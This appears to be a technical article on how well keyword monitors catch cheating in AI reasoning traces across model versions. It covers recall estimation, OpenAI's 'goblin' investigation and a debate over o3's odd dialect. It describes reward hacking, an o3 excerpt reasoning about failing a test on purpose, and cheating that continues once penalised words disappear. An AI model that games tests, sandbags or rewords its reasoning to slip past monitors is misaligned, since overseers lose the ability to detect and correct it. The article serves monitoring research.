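The next table works through two invented cases. In the first, the new model cheats twice as often as the old one but describes much of its cheating in new words. In the second, the new model cheats as often as the old one but also uses listed words in harmless work.

| | Old model | New model, cheating in new words | New model, listed words in harmless work |
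|---|---|---|---|
| True rate, $p$ | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Recall, $R$ | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| False-positive rate, $F$ | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 6.4% | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| Precision | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Estimate of $p$ from the old $R$ and $F$ | 5.0% | 4.9% | 13.6% |

In the middle column, cheating has doubled but the flag rate has hardly moved. A careful developer might try to correct for the monitor's errors by solving the formula for $p$:

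$$p = \frac{\text{flag rate} - F}{R - F}.$$

With the old values of $R$ and $F$, this gives 4.9%, so the correction makes the mistake look more exact. Measuring precision doesn't help either, because people who review every flag will find that about 7 in 10 are real, just as before.

In the last column, the same correction makes cheating seem to have nearly tripled. Reviewers would probably notice this problem quickly, because two-thirds of the flags would now be false, but nothing in their daily work would alert them to the doubled cheating in the middle column.

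### Labelling traces that the monitor did not flag

The cases a monitor misses are all among the traces it didn't flag, so measuring recall on a new model requires labeling a fresh sample of its traces that includes unflagged ones. The simplest method is to pick traces at random and have people label them without knowing which ones the monitor flagged.

Suppose 1,000 random traces from the old model contain 50 true cases, of which the monitor flagged 45. Measured recall is 90%, but another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

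$$\frac{\hat R + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the measured recall, $n$ is the number of true cases and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 45 hits among 50 cases, it runs from about 79% to 96%.

The uncertainty here depends on the number of true cases, not the number of labelled traces. At a base rate of 5%, finding 50 cases takes about 1,000 random traces. At 0.1%, it takes about 50,000. Measuring the false-positive rate takes far fewer labelled traces because innocent traces are plentiful. If the monitor flagged 19 of the 950 innocent traces in the 1,000-trace sample, the interval for $F$ is only 1.3% to 3.1%.

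A random sample of a thousand traces from that new model would reveal the hidden doubling. It would contain about 100 true cases, and the monitor would flag about 45 of them. The interval for recall would be 36% to 55%, far below the old one. A drop from 90% to 80% would be harder to establish, since flagging 40 of 50 true cases gives an interval of 67% to 89%, which overlaps with the old one.

A result based on very few cases is almost uninformative. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested whether a model's answer is more reliable when its trace contains no hedging words. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such traces, of which four led to correct answers (57%, with an interval of 25% to 84%). The paper's proposed system ignores this signal for any model that produced fewer than four such traces in a calibration set of 90.

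### Sampling flagged and unflagged traces separately

Most traces aren't flagged, so a random sample contains few flagged ones. Stratified sampling splits the traces into groups, takes a chosen number from each, and scales each group's results up to its full size.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 traces from the new model that cheats in new words. The monitor flagged 630 of them and left 9,370 unflagged. People label 200 flagged traces and find 143 true cases, then label 800 unflagged traces and find 47. The estimates for the whole set are

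$$630 \times \frac{143}{200} \approx 450 \text{ caught}, \qquad 9{,}370 \times \frac{47}{800} \approx 550 \text{ missed}.$$

Recall is therefore about 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. Pooling the labels without scaling up would wrongly give a recall of 75%, or 143 caught cases out of 190.

This design uses the same 1,000 labels as the random sample but narrows the interval only slightly, to about 38% to 52%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the missed cases, which are still rare among the unflagged traces.

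Splitting the unflagged traces again can help more. Suppose a model-based monitor marks 1,000 of them as suspicious, and these contain 500 of the 550 missed cases. If people label 400 of the suspicious traces and 400 of the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls by about half. The sample from the rest is necessary because the model-based monitor also misses cases, and people can't estimate how many from the suspicious traces alone.

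### When the labels share the monitor's blind spot

Labelling a thousand long traces by hand is slow, so a developer may want a language model to do it. This can overstate the word list's recall if the model and the list miss the same cases. For example, a list might catch 45 of 100 true cases. If the labelling model finds those 45 but only 10 of the other 55, the developer will count 55 true cases and report a recall of 82% instead of 45%.

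*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a labelling method with this property. The study looked for moments when a model changes its approach in the middle of a trace. A program first selected traces containing a cue from a hand-made word list, and a language model then judged whether the approach had changed. The study counted any trace without a cue as having no change. That suits a study of explicit reconsideration, but nobody could use these labels to test the same word list, because every change the list misses is labelled as no change.

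Reviewing only what a detector has flagged causes a milder form of the problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents programming problems with test files that the agents could read or edit. They used language-model judges, hidden tests and a check for edited files to detect cheating, then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand and spot-checked some of the others. They assumed the remaining solutions were honest, so, as they acknowledge, their cheating rates are lower bounds.

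Their test of the judges included only 12 confirmed examples of cheating among 308 solutions from two agents, too few to rank the best judges with confidence. Even a judge that caught all 12 could have a true recall as low as 76%.

A language model's error rates as a detector can also change with the material. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used a fixed decision threshold to test how well six language models detect reward hacking, meaning behaviour that satisfies a test without doing the intended task. For the four strongest models with complete results, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long tool-using transcripts than on the other data. These transcripts also differed in task and type of cheating, so length and tool use may not be the cause. Still, a detector that labels short coding answers well may miss many cases of reward hacking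 in an agent's traces. False-positive rates over all the data ranged from 2.2% for the best detector to 35.3% for the worst.

Labels that don't depend on the wording of the trace, such as Baker and colleagues' code patterns for two cheating tricks, avoid much of this problem. A developer can build tasks in which one action is both forbidden and easy to detect, and run them on each new version. The monitor's recall on these tasks applies only to those actions, but it can be compared directly between versions. For other behaviour, the developer should have people label at least part of the sample and compare their labels with the language model's separately for each version.

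### One word list on many models

No published study seems to have tested a fixed list of misbehaviour keywords on successive versions of a model and reported recall and false-positive rates for each version. The closest evidence concerns words for hesitation and self-correction.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied a single fixed list of such words to 120 models and training checkpoints. Their main test used MATH-500, the set of math problems on which Li and colleagues measured language mixing. The table gives a few of their results for "wait".

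| Model | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 91.4% | Below 0.01 |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1 | 95.8% | 0.44 |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 91.0% | 4.52 |
| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 84.9% | 12.68 |

All six models solve most of the problems, but their use of "wait" varies widely. Open-Reasoner-Zero used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The newer openPangu model used it less than a third as often as its predecessor and got more answers right. An alarm limit of 2 per 1,000 tokens would flag typical traces from the last three models in the table and almost none from the first three.

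These rates measure how often a model uses the listed words, not the monitor's recall. Open-Reasoner-Zero may reflect in words that aren't on the list, or it may reflect very little. Kou and colleagues found that none of the other reflective openings on their list, such as "hmm" or "hold on", had replaced "wait" in models of this kind. Such models may still reflect in ordinary sentences, a behavior Yu and colleagues saw when they blocked the usual words.

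Kou and colleagues also devised a test that comes closer to measuring $R$ and $F$, and it needs no labels. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error inserted. The model continued both versions, and a program checked whether a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. The share of continuations with such a word is the hit rate, $HR$, when there was an error, and the false-alarm rate, $FA$, when there wasn't. Two quantities from signal detection theory summarise the result:

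$$d' = z(HR) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(HR) + z(FA)\right].$$

$z$ converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher $d'$ means the words distinguish errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means the model writes the words more readily, whether or not there is an error.

Distinguishing a change in $d'$ from a change in $c$ can help a developer choose a repair. In the invented example, the old monitor's $d'$ falls from 3.3 to 1.9 when the model cheats in new words, and to 2.6 when the model uses listed words in harmless work. Changing the number of hits required for an alarm trades recall against false alarms but generally won't restore the lost $d'$, so the developer has to change the list. If only $c$ has moved, a new threshold may be enough.

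For the OLMo-3 model, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model made the listed words better at separating errors from correct steps, but the model also wrote those words more readily. A match on the list was therefore different evidence of an error before and after training. This result concerns planted arithmetic errors, and there is no equally simple way to plant an intention to cheat.

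Kou and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human experts on how often models revised their work, and found that the judge's labels could show the opposite trend from the experts'. A developer who relied on such a judge to compare two versions of a model could conclude that a behaviour had become rarer when it had become more common.

### The case for a universal list

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) argues that a fixed list of reflection words carries over to other models. Its list came from the traces of two small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The researchers then listed the most frequent reflection words in three other models, including gpt-oss-20b and one built for finance. "Wait", "maybe", "but", "check", "alternative" and "hmm" appeared on all three lists, and the researchers concluded that their original list captures universal behaviour.

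This overlap doesn't establish a monitor's recall, because two models can share their ten most common reflection words and still differ greatly in how much of their reflection contains any of them. Kou and colleagues also found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B tended to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. A monitor that searches for all of these words would probably still match its traces, but one that searches only for "wait" would find little.

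*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compared a small, carefully chosen list of self-reflection words with GPT-4o-mini's judgements of responses from several families of base models. Different families tended to use different words. The list missed implicit reflection and matched some passages that contained no reflection. GPT-4o-mini also made mistakes on long and complex responses.

Pandey and colleagues avoided a fixed list for this reason. They started with a common set of hedging and checking words and expanded it for each model, using 90 unlabelled traces. Even with these lists, among the four models whose full traces were visible, the share of traces with no hedging word ranged from 4.3% for Qwen3 4B to 30.2% for gpt-oss-20b. Answers from those traces were right 90% to 97% of the time across the four models. So a signal can keep roughly the same meaning across models even when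 its frequency differs sevenfold, but a developer has to check this with known answers or labels.

### What happened to "delve"

Researchers who study scientific publishing have more experience with word lists that go out of date. They usually can't tell whether an author used a language model, so they count words that such models favour. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found 319 style words whose frequency jumped after ChatGPT's release. From these it estimated that language models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a biomedical database. The true share was probably higher, because the method misses processed abstracts that contain none of the words.

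In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from one publisher for the same 80 terms in every year from 2021 to 2025. Thirty of the terms were less common in 2025 than in 2024. The table gives the share of articles that contained each of three of the terms.

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
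| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Suppose an analyst treats each word's 2021 frequency as its false-positive rate and attributes any excess to language models. The use of language models would then appear to have fallen by 64% between 2024 and 2025 if measured by "delve", but to have risen by 49% if measured by "underscores". These estimates can't both be right, and the frequencies alone don't show which word has kept its recall.

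A longer list loses less when one word falls out of use, because the words tend to occur together. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59.3% of the biomedical papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore". A list with both words would still match those papers if "delve" disappeared from them. But the words on a long list can also become less common overall. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), the combined rate of marker words in engineering abstracts peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and had fallen to 51.5 by December.

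Researchers have disagreed about why "delve" declined. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that its use began to drop in April 2024, just after several papers had publicised the word as a sign of ChatGPT. Another group had attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o that May. Geng and Trotta replied that a new model would have caused a later drop, and that authors were probably avoiding words with a bad reputation. Their timing argument is convincing for the start of the decline.

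Newer models seem to have contributed to later changes in vocabulary. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from four families revise the same 2,000 abstracts from 2022, using the same prompts. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate". Since no author edited these texts, the difference must come from the models. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found a similar pattern with five models from three providers. The models' word choices seemed to depend more on their generation than on their provider. A Korean model released in late 2024 used the words that had peaked in published abstracts that year. A keyword list fixed in 2024 would therefore tend to undercount later AI use.

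Of this evidence, the experiment by Geng and colleagues applies best to reasoning traces. The published articles are a weaker guide, because authors choose which output to keep and can delete a suspicious word, whereas nobody normally edits a trace before the monitor reads it. Researchers also don't know which articles involved a language model, so they can't calculate recall. They do have years of text from before ChatGPT, which show how often people used each word on their own. A monitor's developer has no comparable supply of traces from a time when models never cheated.

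Lists of misbehaviour words may also be more durable than lists of style words, but nobody has measured whether they are. "Delve" is a habit of style, and a model can drop it without changing what it writes about. "Hack" names the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, so a model that plans openly may be more likely to keep using it or a similar word.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, used several groups of marker words to estimate how many 2024 papers involved a language model. Most groups gave estimates between about 5% and 12%, so the choice of words alone could more than double the estimate. As a check, Gray also counted "red", "blue" and "yellow", which language models have no obvious reason to favour, and found an unexplained increase of only 0.6%. A monitor's developer can track a few neutral words in the same way. If their rates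 jump along with those of the listed words, the cause is more likely to be a change in the length, subject or processing of the traces than in how the model describes cheating.

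## Finding out why the vocabulary changed

When a monitor's recall drops, a developer can add the new words to its list. But if the cause of the change persists, the list will need updating again for the next version of the model. The remedy also depends on the cause. A faulty reward has to be removed, while a habit copied from training data requires filtering that data. The best-documented search for such a cause concerns the word "goblin", which OpenAI's models overused in their answers rather than their reasoning traces. Most of the method would work on traces too.

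### How OpenAI traced "goblin"

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

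With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". If each response counts equally, the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

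If the word had come from an internet fashion, its use should have spread more evenly. The playful instruction explained part of the concentration in its use, but the word had also grown more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its model training had contributed.

The team used Codex to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words made no difference to the score, that would happen in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but even if there were only 21, 16 or more would lean that way by chance only about 1% of the time.

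Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured their playfulness, as OpenAI intended, rather than the word "goblin" itself. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same outputs and scoring them again. The result matters for the repair, because a reward for general playfulness could promote another playful word after "goblin" is removed.

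OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, so the reward alone didn't explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. The team therefore tracked the word's rate during training, with and without the instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the Nerdy rate had quadrupled from 100 to 400 per million words, a rate of 2 elsewhere would have risen to about 8. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy conversations to the others.

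Finally, the team searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". They found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's outputs become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training makes the word even more common.

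OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

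GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit could survive without the Nerdy instruction. It is weaker evidence that the model learned the habit from the fine-tuning data, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the faulty reward was still in use during part of GPT-5.5's training.

### Applying the method to reasoning traces

A developer with access to training records can make the same comparisons for a word in reasoning traces. For each prompt $k$ that produced some traces with the word and some without, the developer takes the difference between their average rewards, then averages the differences over all $K$ such prompts:

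$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar r_k^{\text{with}} - \bar r_k^{\text{without}}\right)$$

The developer has to compare traces from the same prompt because hard questions tend to produce longer traces and lower rewards, and a longer trace is more likely to contain any given word. Length can distort the comparison even within a prompt, so the developer should also compare traces of similar length.

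If $\Delta$ is positive, training will probably make the word more common. Even a tiny preference can have a large effect. Suppose 16 attempts at a question are equally good, but two contain an odd word and get a slightly higher reward for it. DeepSeek's formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so those two attempts get an advantage of about 2.6 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. OpenAI may use a different formula, but this is one way a slight preference could make an odd word common.

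Training may have caused the change even if $\Delta$ is near zero. A few successful traces may have contained the word by accident early on, and training would have reinforced it along with everything else in them. To test this, the developer can repeat the training from the same checkpoint with different random choices. If each run ends up with different odd words, accident is the more likely explanation.

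If a word's rate jumps when a new stage of training begins, the developer should examine that stage's data and rewards first. But finding the word in the fine-tuning data doesn't prove that the data caused the jump. If the model already used the word 50 times per million and the data contains it at the same rate, fine-tuning on that data is unlikely to change the rate.

Outsiders can't do any of this for o3, because they have neither its training records nor its raw traces in bulk. The debate about what caused its dialect therefore relies on published excerpts, a few statistics and comparisons with other model families.

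### Schoen's case for drift as the default

Bronson Schoen, the Apollo researcher who worked with OpenAI on the metagaming study, argues that outcome-based training changes what words mean unless the developer acts to prevent it. The reward doesn't depend on whether words keep their ordinary meanings. He compares this to the shorthand he uses for notes on his phone, which has changed so much over the years that nobody else could read it. He doesn't argue that models invent new languages or that all of them end up in loops.

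The strongest support is the change in words such as "watchers" during a capability-only part of o3's training. According to the notes to Schoen's interview on The Cognitive Revolution, o3's odd vocabulary also grew faster on GPQA than on alignment tasks. OpenAI adds that it saw the same rise in metagaming in more recent training runs, and that reasoning about the reward process also increased when it gave further capability training to models that had already had safety training. However, these later results concern what the models reason about, and a model can reason more about graders without changing its vocabulary.

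Schoen has an idea of why the subject comes up so often. In the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, he suggested imagining a model that has seen only tasks that reward the outcome, and asking when it would help the model to think about how the reward works. He wrote that even on ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs, o3's reasoning was often similarly preoccupied with what "the grader" might check. A model that reasons about something this often, in tasks that don't name it, has many chances to settle on its own words for it.

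He also cites evidence from other companies. DeepSeek reported poor readability and mixed languages in R1-Zero, and took steps to fix both in R1. In a paper on a coding model, Meta reported that gibberish usually lowers the reward and so declines early in reinforcement learning. But it can increase later if some attempts succeed despite it, especially in software engineering tasks. Meta's finding is useful because its model has no obvious connection with o3.

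Many other models write clean traces, but Schoen thinks their developers may have put pressure on the wording, directly or by accident. On this view, a trace that suddenly reads like a polished answer is a reason to ask what the developer did to it.

### Nostalgebraist's case for o3 as an outlier

Nostalgebraist, who re-ran the R1 experiment, has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other model families, and found none nearly as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If training produced a dialect like o3's whenever nobody intervened, some other developer should have ended up with something similar by following a simple recipe without much concern for readability. DeepSeek more or less trained R1-Zero this way, but Nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more readable than o3's.

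The alternative explanation is that training only weakly determines the wording. Plain English and a private dialect may both work well enough, and small details of the training setup, or the model's style before reinforcement learning begins, may decide which one a model ends up with. Nostalgebraist allows that o3 might have had much less pressure on its wording than every other model, but would need more evidence about how companies trained those models before accepting this.

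Anthropic's models seemed to support this view at first. As Nostalgebraist understood it, Anthropic had stopped rewarding the content of traces with Claude 4.5, but still fine-tuned new models on traces from older ones before reinforcement learning. The traces stayed readable, as they should if a good starting point is enough. It later emerged that errors had exposed some traces to the reward in several later models. Schoen had long argued that Anthropic's traces showed clear signs of pressure on their wording. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had disagreed at first, came to suspect that every Anthropic model has in effect had significant training on its traces. Nostalgebraist replied that the case for o3 as an outlier doesn't depend on Anthropic's models, because all the other model families can still be compared with it.

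Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that Schoen's theory seemed to fit any observation, since Schoen could count strange traces as evidence for drift and say that clean traces showed only that somebody had intervened. Schoen had used R1 in both ways, first citing the paper that found its traces illegible and later attributing its readable traces to DeepSeek's countermeasures. He answered that DeepSeek had described both the problem in R1-Zero and the countermeasures in its own paper, so he wasn't inventing them after the fact.

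Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the illegibility paper gave R1-Zero a mean score of 4.59 and R1 4.30, which suggests that the countermeasures did little. The re-run has since weakened this argument. If R1's real score is about 2.3 and R1-Zero's is correct, the countermeasures made a large difference. But a serving fault may have spoiled R1-Zero's score too.

The complaint is fair for any model whose training is secret, because its traces can't be evidence for either side. Of the few remaining models, R1-Zero and Meta's model suggest that outcome-based training can make traces harder to read, and o3 suggests that it can change what words mean. None of them shows that such training normally produces a dialect as strange as o3's.

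OpenAI's newer models don't help much in finding out why the vocabulary changed. The accidental grading that OpenAI reported affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. Cleaner traces from any of these could result from better training or from that grading. GPT-5.5 wasn't affected, so its traces would be more informative, unless it learned its style from the traces of a model that was.

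### 1a3orn's case for style from earlier data

1a3orn, who wrote the typology of strange traces, puts more weight on what a model is trained on before reinforcement learning. Between general training on web text and reinforcement learning, developers often add midtraining, which trains the model on selected material that can include another model's traces. 1a3orn thinks this stage largely determines the style of the reasoning, and expects companies to alternate between midtraining and reinforcement learning several times.

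On this account, even strange shorthand can come from human writing. 1a3orn's main example is the clipped notes of DeepSeek-V3.2, since one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and only 89 with the words written out.

This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3.2 better than o3, because people don't write "vantage illusions parted" in their notes. For o3, 1a3orn blames a weakness or a bug in the reinforcement learning. On this account, a better setup would have produced both clearer traces and better results, so OpenAI has no reason to keep the dialect and its models should eventually lose it. 1a3orn also warns that if GPT-5 learned its odd words from o3, the two models should be counted as one case of a strange dialect.

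Schoen replied that whether a phenomenon happens is a separate question from whether better training could remove it. He agrees that easy remedies probably exist, but doubts that companies will be disciplined enough to use them. Part of the dispute is therefore shallower than its tone suggests, since a developer could accept that o3's dialect was an avoidable mistake and still expect similar mistakes in other models.

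### What o3's traces looked like before safety training

For some time, Schoen assumed that capability training had caused all of o3's strange language. Then OpenAI released a few traces from the late checkpoint, which had been through capability training but not yet any safety training. These traces already contained "vantage", "illusions" and "Myself", and words such as "watchers" had changed their meaning. But the long repeated strings, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", were far rarer than in the released model.

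Safety training is therefore the main suspected cause of the loops. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a method called deliberative alignment that lets the model reason about safety policies when a request might be unsafe. Schoen says this included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and he was surprised that it seemed to make the traces harder to read.

Schoen concluded from the result that his critics should stop treating the loops as the main phenomenon, since the change in meaning came first and happened without them. Nostalgebraist agreed that the loops probably did nothing useful, but found even the early traces much harder to read than those of any other model family. The result also raised a problem for Schoen's explanation that unknown pressure had made other models' traces cleaner, because the one case of pressure on o3's traces that outsiders knew about had made them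 worse.

Schoen objected that this confuses two kinds of pressure. Imitating sample traces in fine-tuning isn't the same as earning a reward for traces that look acceptable, and the two could easily have opposite effects on readability. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means we can't use the o3 result to predict how either kind of pressure will affect another model.

1a3orn had already counted o3 as the one clear case of a strange dialect, but argued that calling a grader a "watcher" is jargon and that bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a new language in five minutes. Schoen answered that nobody was claiming a new language, and that the changes in meaning went well beyond slightly more formal senses of familiar words. The label hardly matters for a keyword monitor, because a single jargon term can take the place of a listed word in the trace.

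The case against safety training is also incomplete, because it relies on comparing traces from before and after, and something else may have changed in between. OpenAI could check by applying only the fine-tuning on traces to the late checkpoint and counting the loops.

### The suspicion that OpenAI trained o3 to hide

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* claims that o3's traces "were clearly optimized for illegibility" to the watchers o3 often mentioned. If OpenAI had punished o3 for incriminating thoughts, the model might have learned to write in a way that graders couldn't follow.

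A detailed reply to the essay disputes this. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that it couldn't train policy compliance or user preferences into the trace if it wanted to monitor the model's real thoughts. That December, OpenAI wrote in its paper on deliberative alignment that it avoided direct pressure on traces during reinforcement learning. The reply also argues that traces that are hard for people to read aren't necessarily hard to monitor. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, o3 did about as well as o4-mini and better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are much cleaner.

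OpenAI's later errors show that company statements can't rule out an accident. But the monitorability result is hard to reconcile with a dialect meant to conceal reasoning, and o3 often writes about deception in plain words. The fine-tuning on traces is a better-supported explanation for the loops, and it doesn't require any intention to hide.

### Do the odd words do any work?

If the odd words help o3 reason, training will tend to preserve them, and removing them may reduce its performance somewhat. If they are useless, a developer can filter them out with less risk. Schoen combines both possibilities, guessing that some accident of training makes a word common and that the word then becomes occasionally useful to the model.

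One user tested whether the words are just padding by adding some of them to a request for a Sudoku puzzle. o3 ignored them, but it commented when the user added other random words, such as "glitch" and "quantum". When a second user tried the same random words, o3 made only a passing remark about a "glitchy feel". It also briefly mentioned near-synonyms of its own words, such as "renounce" and "sauce". The users could see only summaries of the reasoning, and a model may ignore nonsense in a prompt for many reasons, so the experiment is weak evidence.

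The published traces contain evidence that the odd words are not pure padding. In one passage, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" the user's because it ranks higher, which is close to the normal meaning. o3 more often misplaces "overshadow", without the final "s". "Overshadow" is a single token for o3 and "overshadows" is three, so the model could learn a strange habit with one form and not the other. In the sandbagging tests, 100 of the 114 appearances of "marinade" were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". Random padding would vary more, although a stock phrase can still serve no purpose.

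Schoen's published excerpts include a case from before safety training. o3 was reasoning about whether to fail a test on purpose and raised the concern that nobody could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It then wrote "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance", and reasoned that only a cunning model would fail. The phrase "overshadow parted illusions" comes just before the decisive step, but the argument is the same without it. The phrase might mark a change of direction, as "wait" sometimes does, or it might have no function.

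A fair way to test whether the odd words are useful is to replace only those words in one copy of a trace, replace an equal number of ordinary words in another, and compare the results. Cutting off the trace at the first odd word and asking for an answer would be a mistake. Suppose a model has to add 18, 25, 40 and 7, and writes "18 + 25 is 43, marinade, 43 + 40 is 83, marinade, 83 + 7 is 90". Cutting the trace at the first "marinade" will lower accuracy, but only because it also removes two sums.

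Even if such a test showed that the words affect a model's decisions, it wouldn't show what they mean. Schoen warns that o3's traces are "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why it acted as it did. A developer may therefore learn that "overshadow" affects a decision and still not know whether to put it on a list of warning words.

### How one model's words reach the next

"Marinade" and "illusions" turn up in the traces of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which suggests that these models inherited the words from o3. 1a3orn thinks OpenAI saved time by training them partly on o3's traces. They could also share a base model with o3 or have started from one of its checkpoints. All of these routes would pass on the same habits, so we can't tell from the words alone which one OpenAI used. GPT-5 also writes empty quotation marks, which readers hadn't seen in o3, and this suggests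 that it didn't simply copy an existing dialect.

Another participant asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter the strange traces out. Perhaps nearly every o3 trace contains something odd, so a strict filter would leave little to train on. 1a3orn guessed that OpenAI filtered lightly because it was wary of doing more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b doesn't use the dialect, and Schoen's best guess, which he calls uninformed, is that someone removed it after the model had learned from another model's outputs. If so, filtering can work, at least for words as conspicuous as these.

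A habit that nobody has noticed is harder to filter out. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says experiments have found goals and values passing through reasoning traces even after filtering aimed against some of them. It says this in response to the objection that unwanted values shouldn't be passed on because developers choose traces for their success at tasks. Redwood Research has a related worry about Anthropic's errors. If a model learned to hide its intentions in its traces, later models that start from those traces could partly inherit that habit.

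A tidy style can also look natural when a model has inherited it from an earlier one. If a company rewards tidy traces in one model and then trains the next on those traces, the second model will write tidily even if its own training never rewarded wording. Anyone who uses the second model as evidence about the effects of outcome-based training needs to know where its starting traces came from.

Inheritance can't explain where a word originally came from. OpenAI traced "goblin" back to a reward. Nobody outside OpenAI has identified a similar origin for "marinade", and if it spread from a few lucky traces, there may be no particular reward to find.

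### Penalties on length and on particular words

Developers also change traces deliberately. Many penalise long reasoning because it costs money. A mild penalty may only remove filler, but a stronger one can lead a model to use abbreviations or leave out steps. Either change can remove the words a keyword monitor searches for.

A penalty on particular words can do more damage if it stops the model from describing what it is doing. If a reward favoured traces in capital letters, the model could still write "I WILL HACK THE TESTS", and any monitor that ignores capitalisation would catch it. If training penalised the word "hack" but still rewarded cheating, the easiest way to score well would be to keep cheating and describe it differently or not at all. OpenAI saw something like this when it penalised "bad thoughts" in 2025.

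The causes call for different checks:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| A reward favours the word | Whether traces with the word score higher on the same prompt |
| The word spread by accident | Whether repeated runs from the same checkpoint produce different odd words |
| Fine-tuning taught the word | Whether the word is more common in the data than it was in the model beforehand |
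| Safety training disturbed the style | Whether the change appears when only that stage is added |
| A length penalty shortened the wording | Whether abbreviations become more common as the penalty increases |
| A penalty suppressed the word | Whether the behaviour continues after the word disappears |

Only the last check requires a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the trace, such as a search of the code for a known cheat. It is also the most important check for a monitor, because a penalty of this kind removes the words the monitor was built to find.

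## Choosing other monitors and keeping a word list current

If training penalises the words on a list, the developer needs a monitor that depends on something else, such as the meaning of a whole passage, the model's activations or its actions. These monitors require more compute, labels or access than a keyword list, and a new model version can also make them less reliable.

### What each kind of monitor needs

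A word-frequency classifier stays closest to a keyword list, but labelled traces decide which words matter. The usual method is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a word a high score if the word is frequent in one trace and rare across the collection. In its simplest form, the score of word $w$ in trace $d$ is

$$\text{count}(w,d)\cdot\ln\frac{N}{n_w},$$

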